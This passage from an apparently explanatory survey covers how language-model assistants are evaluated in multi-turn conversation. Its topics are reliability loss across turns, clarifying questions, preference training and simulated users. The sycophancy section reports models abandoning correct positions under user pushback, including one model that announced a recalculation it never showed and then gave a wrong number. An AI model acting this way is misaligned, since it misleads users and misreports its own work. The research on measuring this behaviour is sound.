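where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in a good run, and unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one. They then average both over all instructions.

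In an example adapted from the paper, two models each attempt ten problems ten times. The steady model solves six problems every time and the other four never, so its mean score is 60. Its runs on each problem are identical, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The erratic model solves three problems in six runs out of ten, another six in seven runs out of ten, and the last one never. Its mean is also 60, but on nine of the ten problems its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th is 0. Averaged over all ten problems, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. After a wrong answer, trying again is pointless with the steady model but probably worthwhile with the erratic one.

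When the 15 models received an instruction one piece per turn instead of all at once, they could often still do the task, but far less reliably. Their aptitude fell by an average of 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

These measures are rather coarse for the four tasks marked simply right or wrong. A problem that a model solves in eight runs out of ten has an unreliability of 100, the same as one it solves in five. The large rise in unreliability therefore mostly reflects problems that went from always solved to sometimes solved, and gives little information about how often they were still solved.

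Reducing the randomness of a model's replies doesn't help much in conversation. The temperature setting controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word. In the preprint, lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation, with the simulated user's temperature left at 1. A small difference in an early reply can lead to a different conversation. The paper's practical advice is to ask the model to consolidate the requirements, then to paste the result into a new chat.

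### Why the models fail

Laban and colleagues think that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on those assumptions even when new details contradict them. In the code and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The experiment didn't control when the models answered, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the problems. Answers also grew longer over a conversation, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single message, as though the models were adding to old drafts instead of starting again.

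An experiment with a recap gives firmer evidence. After giving the model every piece of the task over several turns, the simulated user said that the earlier answers were wrong, listed all the pieces in one message, and asked for another attempt. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 in ordinary conversation, 76.6 after a recap, and 90.9 when it got the list at the start. The recap contained all the information, so missing details can't explain the 14-point gap between the last two scores. The earlier conversation, or being told that its answers were wrong, must have made the model worse. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn gave 65.3, and warning the model in advance that details would arrive over several turns raised scores by about one point.

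Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect when they planted wrong answers in chat histories, except in reasoning models. When a task was spread over several turns, however, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost as much performance as the others. This may be because recomputing a sum is easier than noticing a misunderstood request.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a rival explanation that puts more weight on the user. It calls the simulated users "lazy" because they let wrong assumptions stand, and it reports recovering much of the lost performance by rewriting the user's messages to make their intention explicit before the model answers. In the earlier example comparing guessing with asking a question, $p$ was the share of users who correct a wrong guess. The simulated users rarely object, so $p$ is close to zero here, which is where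 guessing does worst. Performance might fall less with users who speak up.

Laban and colleagues instead expect real conversations to go worse, because people also misunderstand, give up and change their minds. Their simulation can't settle this, but it does cover a common situation. In a study they cite by Chang and colleagues, people who had to type a complete problem into a chat gave all of it only 34% of the time. Few people would reveal one fact per message, but when Laban and colleagues split 31 complex instructions into just two pieces, GPT-4o's unreliability still rose from 19 to 49. With eight pieces it reached 71.

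### Newer models and attempted remedies

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the six tasks with newer models. The average fall in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The improvement may be smaller than this because, according to the article, the 33% compares conversation with the list of pieces, whereas the 39% compares it with the original instruction. Measured against the list, the earlier fall was about 36%.

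The design also works with speech, where it clearly reversed the ranking of two models. In *SCB* (2026), a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with native audio got 85.0% of complete questions right and GPT-4o Realtime got 70.0%. With the details spread over several turns, Gemini scored 55.0% and GPT-4o scored 76.6%. Anyone who used the scores on complete questions to choose between them for a voice assistant would have picked the one that did much worse in conversation.

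Training can remove most of the fall, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, began with the observation that a model already knows how to solve the problem when it sees all the pieces together. They first trained each model on examples in which the assistant waits or asks until it has enough information. Then they used the model as its own teacher. One copy reads the list, the other goes through the conversation, and training makes the second copy's final answer resemble the first's:

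$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{Y}} D_{\text{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{list}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{conversation}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of token positions in the final answer, and each $p_t$ is a copy's probability distribution over the next token. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.5 in arithmetic on the list and 44.7 in conversation. Afterwards, it scored 71.7 in conversation. The larger Phi-4's conversation score rose from 61.2 to 82.4, compared with 89.4 on the list. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, conversation scores reached 92% to 100% of the original list scores. The smallest model's list score fell by 7.6 points. Four remedies that needed no training, such as telling the model to wait, were much less effective.

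The experiment is also a better test than the timing data of whether answering early lowers scores, because the researchers changed the behaviour directly. Teaching Llama-3.1-8B only to wait and ask raised its score from 44.7 to 55.6. Answering early therefore accounts for part of the problem, but a model that has learned to wait can still fail to combine the information from different turns.

These gains may not fully carry over to real users, because the test doesn't penalize waiting. The simulated user always has another piece to offer, and only the best answer counts. The Lisbon couple might have nothing to add after giving their dates and budget, and an assistant that kept asking would annoy them. Chen and colleagues tried users who gave a false value and corrected it later, and accuracy stayed about the same, but they leave a systematic test of less cooperative users to others.

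*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests waiting more strictly. Its benchmark labels each point in 423 conversations by whether the user has said enough for an answer. In 21% of the conversations, the user gives all the necessary information early, so waiting a fixed number of turns doesn't work. Eight people checked the original labels and found that some details labeled necessary only confirmed a default. A model that answered before hearing those details had not answered too early.

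### Histories written by people and by models

The practice conversations in *Found in Conversation* can contain replies the model has just written or stock replies from a fixed collection. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.7 on arithmetic with its own replies and 60.0 with stock replies, as the theory of accumulating errors would predict.

Replies written by someone else can also distort a test. Tests of conversational question answering, in which a person asks a series of questions about a text, traditionally used recorded dialogues between two people. The system received each recorded question along with the human answers to all the earlier ones. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, published in 2022, Huihan Li, Tianyu Gao and colleagues instead had people talk to the systems and judge their answers. These conversations were very different from the recorded ones, and the systems ranked differently than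 they had on the benchmark.

If the system's own answers replace the human ones in the recorded dialogue, later questions may no longer fit. A question such as "When did she leave the band?" makes little sense if only the human answer mentioned a band. In the study, rewriting such questions to fit the system's answers brought the automatic results closer to people's judgements. The systems predate ChatGPT, so their rankings no longer matter. But the study is one of the few to compare a fixed-history ranking with a live one for the same systems, and the two disagreed.

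### Keeping a position when the user objects

The snowball problem rewards a model for changing its answer when it learns something new. A model can also change its answer merely because the user dislikes it, which is a form of sycophancy. The standard test is SYCON-Bench, which Hong and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025). It has 500 conversations of five turns each. In some, the model defends an assigned side in a debate, and in others the user asks questions that rest on a stereotype or a false premise. The user then keeps pressing the model to change its position, and a judge model decides after each reply whether the tested model has held it.

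The suite measures how long a model holds out (Turn of Flip) and how often it changes sides (Number of Flips). Suppose a model keeps its position for two turns, gives in on the third, returns to its position on the fourth and gives in again on the fifth. Its Number of Flips is 3. Its Turn of Flip is 3 if one counts the turn on which it first gave in, and 2 if one counts only the turns before that. Later papers describe Turn of Flip in both ways, so a difference of one turn between two papers may come only from how they counted.

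*Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) ran SYCON-Bench on up to 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The mean flip rate was 33.8% in debates, 65.9% on false premises and 76.4% on stereotypes. The debates covered only ten of the models, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models. None of the models named here is recent.

There is less evidence on newer models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 judged an action morally acceptable in all 21 preliminary runs, then called it wrong after the user expressed a fairly confident opinion. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 54 steps of arithmetic to an answer on the correct side. After a similar remark from the user, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a wrong number. The researchers picked these examples from cases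 where the model had flipped, so they show that newer models still do this, but not how often. Each example also involves only one remark, not repeated pressure.

Pressuring a model over several turns can make it more or less likely to give in than pressuring it in one message. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the two approaches on models that reason about images. Spreading the pressure out made sycophantic reasoning more common on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, and less common on the other datasets. *TRUTH DECAY*, a 2025 benchmark, also uses long exchanges, with feedback, challenges and attempts at persuasion. Scores from such tests are hard to compare because each applies its own kind of pressure.

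*FIGS* (2026) points out a deeper limitation of SYCON-Bench. The user never gives the model a good reason to change its position, so every change counts as a failure. A model that ignored everything the user said would get a perfect score, but it would also keep its answer of three hours even after being told that the snowballs melt. In the debates, the user repeats the same objection word for word in every round. Like MT-Bench, the suite puts the model's own replies in the history, but nothing the model says can persuade the user or draw out a better argument.

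### When the model has to find things out

In Laban and colleagues' test, a model that never asks a question still receives all the information eventually. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't provide missing information unless the model asks for it. One of its tests uses 46 situation puzzles, which are short, seemingly paradoxical stories with a hidden explanation. The model has 20 rounds, and in each it can ask a yes-or-no question or propose a solution. A judge model that has the explanation answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", and marks proposed solutions as correct or incorrect.

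None of the six models solved any puzzle from the story alone, so a test that allowed no questions would have shown no difference between them. When they could ask questions, Gemini-3-flash solved 14 puzzles (30.4%), GPT-5-mini 8 (17.4%) and Qwen3-max 2 (4.3%). The gap between the first two could easily be luck. Several of the six, including the two leaders, were the faster, cheaper versions in their families, and larger models might do better.

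Another test is closer to what people ask of assistants. The model has to build a web page from an incomplete description. In each of 20 rounds, it submits a version and asks one yes-or-no question about how that version differs from the target. All six models improved, but not by much. Grok-4.1-fast gained the most, going from 53.19 to 57.12, while Kimi-k2 went from 48.88 to 49.03.

Yue and colleagues also tried 52 hard mathematics problems, letting the model check individual steps with a judge that had the solution. They compared this with several independent attempts using about the same number of tokens, and reported that the independent attempts understated what the models could do. The comparison isn't quite even, since the judge's replies give the model information it doesn't have when it works alone. The puzzles and web pages are therefore better evidence of how well models ask useful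 questions, although the users in those tasks give only one-word answers.

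## What preference optimisation does to conversational behaviour

Most chat assistants have already had preference training by the time anyone tests them in conversation. Experiments on finished assistants therefore can't show whether that training made them worse at asking questions and noticing misunderstandings, or whether they were never good at either. To find out, researchers need to compare the same model before and after preference training.

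### Why labels on single replies can favour guessing

A person labelling preference pairs usually reads the conversation so far and ranks possible next replies. If the user's request is ambiguous, one reply may assume a particular meaning and answer in full, while the other asks a short question. The answer looks finished, and the labeller doesn't see what the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that labellers therefore tend to prefer complete answers that presume too much, but they did not test this on labellers.

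*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a judge model preferring the reply that led to worse code. A user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. Reply B asks what the user needs. The judge rated A as more helpful. But when a simulated user continued both conversations, A led to faulty code, while B led to code that passed every test. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake.

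Stored preference data also contain a slight bias against questions. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraFeedback, the dataset used in many of the method papers, and found a question in 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of rejected ones. The questions may not have caused the rejections, since a weaker model could both ask more questions and give worse answers. Either way, DPO makes whatever is typical of rejected responses less likely.

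### Grounding acts before and after training

People in conversation regularly check that they understand each other, which linguists call grounding. Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds of grounding act:

- a clarifying question, which checks what the other person meant;
- a follow-up question, which asks for more about something already understood;
- an acknowledgement, such as "I see", that makes up the whole message.

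The experiment used 300 written conversations between people, 100 from each of three collections covering emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a language model received the conversation up to that point and generated its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and model messages. Because the histories are fixed, the experiment measures whether a model's messages include attempts to establish understanding, but not whether those attempts succeed.

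GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In emotional support, 10.8% of its messages were follow-up questions, compared with 27.9% of the human supporters', and it never asked a clarifying question. But in the English lessons, it asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did.

A model could also use these acts often but at the wrong moments. To check for this, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa,

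$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model and the person agree on whether a turn calls for a given act, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When two people working as therapists or counsellors independently wrote the next message in the same conversations, their kappa was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgements. GPT-3.5's agreement with the original supporters was 0.12 and 0.03.

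To study the effects of training, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on example dialogues and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human preferences using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. The table shows the share of emotional-support messages containing each act, with kappa in brackets.

| Model | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
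| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral before preference training | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral after DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama before preference training | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama after DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama after PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Follow-up questions became rarer in all three cases, but Mistral produced more acknowledgements after DPO, and clarifying questions became slightly more common in two of the three. Preference training therefore didn't make all grounding acts rarer, but agreement with people about when to use them fell for every one.

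The Mistral differences are small compared with their margins of error. DPO also started from the version with the highest agreement, so some of the fall could be a return to a more typical value. But across ten versions saved during DPO, agreement declined as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. A lucky starting point wouldn't explain a steady decline, although all ten versions came from one training run.

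Prompting can easily make a model ask more questions. When GPT-3.5 was told to clarify, follow up and acknowledge where appropriate, follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of its messages, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people on follow-up questions roughly doubled, to 0.26, but its agreement on clarifying questions was no better than chance.

### Labels based on later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi kept DPO and changed the labels, so that a clarifying question counts as good if it leads to a good answer. They used short factual questions for which several annotators had supplied answers, and treated each answer as what a different user wanted. A model wrote six possible clarifying questions for each original question. A simulated user responded to each of these on behalf of every user, and a model then gave its final answer. The score of a clarifying question $q$ is the share of the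 $k$ users who got the answer they expected:

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i].$$

Suppose four people ask who won the football final, and they don't all mean the same sport. A direct answer that suits two of them scores 0.5. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 0.75, so it becomes the preferred response. If the question led to the right answer for only two, the scores would be equal, and the direct answer would be preferred because the researchers wanted to discourage needless questions.

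The training questions came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other readings of the same searches. The researchers tested the models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions and scored them by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of expected answers it finds. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same candidate questions but ranked the questions with a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. All the systems in this table always ask a clarifying question before answering.

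| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO with labels from later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Single-turn labels helped Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models. Labels from later turns outperformed single-turn labels by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The candidate questions were the same, so the labels probably caused the difference.

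Some of this gain may have little to do with ambiguity. Labels from later turns beat single-turn labels by 6.7 to 7.3 points on questions with only one accepted answer, but by only 2.5 to 5.0 points on ambiguous questions, where clarifying ought to matter more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user's replies contain hints, because it has access to the expected answer. The researchers counted an exchange as a failure if the simulated user stated the answer outright, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without doing that.

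They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time and had an F1 score of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices matched human ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly. Even so, the new labels improved the questions much more than the decision to ask.

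### Comparing whole conversations

Another approach is to compare complete conversations. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) simulated lessons in which one language model teaches another. The student's learning style varies, for example between discussion and lectures. A judge model compares two complete lessons on the same topic and picks the better one, and training makes the teacher more likely to produce the kind of lesson the judge picks. Single-turn RLHF instead compares two possible replies at one point in the lesson.

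Both single-turn and multi-turn training improved whole lessons. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher, the judge preferred lessons after training to lessons before it 70.5% of the time for single-turn training and 89.9% for multi-turn training. With a smaller teacher, the figures were 79.4% and 83.6%. In direct comparisons, multi-turn training beat single-turn training 82% of the time with the larger teacher but only 54.8% with the smaller one.

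This is good evidence that training on single replies can carry over to conversation, although no people took part as students or judges. It may be a favourable case, because the judge giving the single-turn labels was instructed to consider each reply's effect on the whole lesson. Shani and colleagues also tried continuing the lesson from each reply before labelling it, much as Zhang and colleagues did, and found no improvement over ordinary single-turn labels. They suggest that labels based on continued lessons become outdated as training changes how the teacher would continue.

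The most direct comparison between first replies and later ones comes from Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*. Their method, REFUEL, has the current model talk to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The model writes two replies, $y$ and $y'$, and continues the conversation from each. A reward model scores both complete conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and training minimises

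$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[g(y)-g(y')\big]-\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]\Big)^2.$$

As in DPO, $g$ is the change in a reply's log-probability during training, measured here from the previous round. $R$ is the reward for the whole conversation, and $\eta$ controls the size of the change. If $\eta$ is 1 and the conversation following $y$ scores 0.5 higher than the one following $y'$, training aims to raise the log-probability of $y$ by 0.5 more than that of $y'$. Training can therefore reward a clarifying question that leads to a good answer three turns later. Because the model produces its own conversation histories, it also practises dealing with its own earlier mistakes.

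Gao and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REFUEL and with several single-turn methods, including DPO and REBEL, an earlier method of theirs with a similar loss. The single-turn methods learned only from the last reply in a conversation. Each trained model then talked for five turns with a user simulated by Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the original model at every turn, using instructions adapted from AlpacaEval. These are the trained models' win rates on 500 opening prompts:

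| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on stored replies | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| DPO on new replies and new histories | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| REBEL on new replies to stored histories | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6% | 53.6% | 57.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% |

The first column is essentially a small offline benchmark, since every model answers the same opening prompts. REBEL did best on these, beating the original model 60% of the time. By turn five, it had no measurable advantage over the original model and trailed REFUEL by 11 points. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance would not easily explain REBEL's fall, but REFUEL's apparent rise could be noise. Choosing between the two by their first replies would have favoured REBEL, which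 did worse by turn five.

DPO on stored replies did worse still. Its first replies were about as good as the original model's, but its replies at turns three and four lost to the original's clearly more often than they won. A method can therefore look harmless on opening prompts and still make later replies worse, at least with this simulated user and judge.

DPO with fresh replies and histories stayed above 50% throughout, although its lead at turn five was within the margin of error. Single-turn methods also did well in a second experiment, in which the user's messages came from stored dialogues and didn't depend on the model's replies. REBEL trained on stored histories won 70.4% of whole-dialogue comparisons on UltraInteract, the dataset that had supplied the opening prompts for the first experiment. In the first experiment, where the user reacted to the model's replies, it had averaged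 51.5% over the five turns. These results don't establish that the fixed user messages caused the difference, because the experiments also used different reward models in training, and the judge compared individual turns in the first and whole dialogues in the second.

The most important comparison here would score one set of trained models on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard and then test the same models in conversation. Gao and colleagues come close, but their main results don't include either benchmark. Neither do the main results for grounding acts, later-turn labels, simulated lessons or CollabLLM. The trained models are also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. A fall between turn one and turn five is good reason to run the full comparison, but it can't show how many points on Arena-Hard correspond to a given change in conversational performance.

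### When more questions help and when they annoy people

CollabLLM, the method behind the Python example, was also tried out on people. Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating the next few turns and averaging the reward of the resulting conversations:

$$\text{MR}(r_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}}(\tau) + R_{\text{judge}}(\tau) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(\tau),\,1)\,\big|\,h_t,r_t\big].$$

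The reward combines success at the task, a judge model's rating of qualities such as engagement, and a penalty for how much the user has to read and write. The simulated user has a goal that the assistant can't see. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward in several ways, including online DPO.

In simulated conversations, online DPO raised the share of programming problems solved from 9.3% to 13.0% and of hard mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%. Instructing the original model to ask questions gave 11.0% and 12.5% respectively. On document writing, a judge's score for interactivity doubled from 0.46 to 0.92, but this gain is less impressive because training had rewarded interactivity directly.

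The trial with people is more informative. Each of 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or CollabLLM. The workers exchanged at least eight turns with the assistant and gave ratings from 1 to 10.

| | Original model | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
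| Rated the document "good" | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated the document "very good" | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% faster than users of the original model. The paper's main result, a 17.6% increase in satisfaction, matches the gap in "very good" ratings. The percentages fit groups of about 60 people. With groups that size, the gap would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 18 points, so it could just barely be due to chance. The evidence for a gap in engagement is slightly stronger. People rated their own documents, and no independent reader checked whether the writing was better.

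Telling the original model to ask questions worked less well. Users of the model with this instruction took about 6% longer than users of the model without it, based on the reported time savings. One complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given.

Wu and colleagues measured the cost of extra questions on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. Training on programming conversations raised the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asked for clarification from 16.3% to 52.8%. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. If $a$ is the proportion of ambiguous questions, the trained model makes the right choice more often when

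$$0.528a + 0.723(1-a) > 0.163a + 0.904(1-a),$$

which means when $a$ is above about 0.33. Wu and colleagues report an average that gives the two kinds of question equal weight, and on that average the trained model wins by 62.6% to 53.3%. With users whose requests are mostly clear, the original model would choose correctly more often. This calculation treats a needless question as being as bad as a wrong guess. For the couple planning their trip to Lisbon, a needless question costs a few seconds, while a wrong guess about the budget can spoil the whole plan, so the trained model might be the better choice for them even if far fewer than a third of their requests were ambiguous.

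## How far simulated users can stand in for people

Simulated users produced most of the results so far on how assistants behave in conversation, including the falls in score that Laban and colleagues measured and REFUEL's lead at turn five. Researchers use them mainly because they cost less than people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5.33 on each maths-tutoring conversation with a person and $0.09 on each with their best simulated user. But if simulated users react differently from people, tests that rely on them can favour the wrong assistant.

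### How a simulated-user test runs

The tester gives the language model playing the user a goal that the assistant can't see, and usually a user profile. For the couple planning a trip to Lisbon, the goal could be a three-night plan costing at most 600 euros, and the profile could include writing short messages and mentioning money only when asked. The simulated user and the assistant take turns until a stopping rule ends the conversation. Then a program checks the outcome or a judge model reads the transcript.

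Dou and colleagues write the simulated user's message at turn $t$ as

$$y_t \sim \pi_u(\cdot \mid I_u, S_u, H_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_u$ is the model playing the user, $I_u$ is what the user knows and wants, $S_u$ is how the user writes, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only the conversation. If it also saw $I_u$, it could finish the task without asking anything.

Tau-bench, a widely used example, tests customer-service assistants for an airline and an online shop. The simulated customer's instructions specify details such as which flight to change and what to accept instead. The assistant has a database, tools for changing it and a set of company policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state.

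A simulated user's stopping rule can affect the score as much as its goal does. In one study of simulators, the simulated user can't leave before turn four, and every conversation ends by turn ten. Other simulators decide after each reply whether to continue. An assistant that asks several questions before answering will do better with a patient user than with one that leaves early. Scoring also involves choices. *TurnFlow* (2026) uses a model only to extract evidence from the conversation, then applies fixed rules to that evidence to reach a verdict.

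### Role-players and models trained on user messages

Most simulated users are chat assistants instructed to play a user, and their training to write like assistants affects how they write in that role. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 had to reconstruct the hidden last user message in 1,000 WildChat conversations. A judge model rated the real messages as more user-like than GPT-5's in brevity, informality and the pace at which they gave information.

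The alternative is to train a model on what users wrote. UserLM, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained to produce the user's side of WildChat conversations. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared it with prompted versions of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3. They took 1,000 real conversations from 16 domains, summarised each user's task, and had every simulator attempt these tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

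They compared the conversations as populations, because each simulated conversation can look plausible while the whole set is unrealistic. One user who thanks the assistant after every reply is believable, but a thousand of them aren't. The comparison covers eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, language, personal details, knowledge and errors. For those with categories, such as feedback, the measure is the total variation distance,

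$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_c |p_c - q_c|,$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of category $c$ among real and simulated users. Multiplied by 100, it is 0 for identical distributions.

| User | Average turns | User's words per conversation | Distance from real users in feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | – |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.01 | 418 | 45.4 |
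| GPT-5.2 | 5.03 | 659 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with an invented persona | 7.01 | 2,102 | 27.3 |

The prompted simulators wrote far more than people and gave much more positive feedback. The real users had been talking to other chatbots, which may explain some of the difference in feedback. UserLM was closer to people on most measures, but it had two advantages. Some of the real conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data, and its messages were short partly because the recommended settings reject any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. UserLM was worse than GPT-4o-mini at matching when people end a conversation.

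A third method gives a prompted model examples of real reactions. For *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected 135,915 follow-up messages from users of a Chinese assistant. Before each simulated message, their system finds three that real users sent in similar situations and shows them to the model. With these examples, 11 of 12 models worded their messages more like real users. The examples less often made the models react more like users. Among the ten models with complete results on feedback signals, such as dislikes and requests to regenerate an answer, each of three accuracy measures improved for only three models.

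### When single replies and simulated outcomes agree

Hong and colleagues also used their simulated user to test whether judgements of single replies predict how conversations turn out. They compared seven assistants on 1,000 requests. A reward model trained on real users' choices judged the replies in pairs. The simulated user then continued each conversation, reporting its progress and deciding after every reply whether to stay.

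| Assistant | Rank by single replies | Conversations resolved | Conversations abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1 | 37.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| Hunyuan-3 | 3 | 38.7% | 2.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 34.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 37.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 30.7% | 1.9% |

Across seven assistants, the Spearman correlation between the ranking by single replies and the resolution rate was 0.857. This is some of the best evidence for offline comparisons, since the two evaluations used different models in different roles. With so few assistants, though, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.98.

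Resolution and abandonment were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.106, though the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.8. A developer who looked only at single replies or resolution rates would have missed that the simulated users abandoned Claude Opus 4.8 more than twice as often as any other assistant. But the other six had 16 to 22 abandoned conversations each, too few to separate them, so the result is mostly about one unusual assistant.

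Claude ended 66.7% of its first replies with an offer to continue, compared with 35.2% for the next-highest assistant. It had both the most satisfied exits (152) and the most abandonments (47). Across the assistants, such offers correlated at 0.83 with conversations ending early. Hong and colleagues warn that the correlation may partly reflect the simulator's stopping policy, and they don't claim that the offers caused the exits. A simulated user might treat "Would you like me to go on?" as a cue to decide whether to leave, where a person would ignore it.

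The correlation of 0.857 also measures agreement between two automatic evaluators, because no people took part in the continued conversations. Hong and colleagues did check the reward model against 800 choices by real users. It predicted 76.9% of them, or 81.9% when it had the user's profile, compared with 82.7% for human annotators. The simulator's decisions to stay or leave have weaker support.

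### Replacing the simulated user with people

A judge model's realism ratings of simulated users are a poor substitute for comparing them with people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge model scored simulated users 0.851 on average and the reference dialogues 0.772. The simulated conversations were longer and more cooperative, and the judge's instructions rewarded sustained progress.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the full tau-bench procedure with people in place of the simulated customer. They recruited 451 adults in three separate groups, and each group did the same 165 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. They then had 31 simulators do the tasks with the same assistant.

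To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, they first compare how often each shows a particular behaviour. If the rate is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of about 7. Averaging such scores gives four behavioural components: communication style ($D_1$), how much information the user provides ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$) and reactions to errors ($D_4$). The User-Sim Index combines them with two others:

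$$\text{USI} = \tfrac16\big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\big].$$

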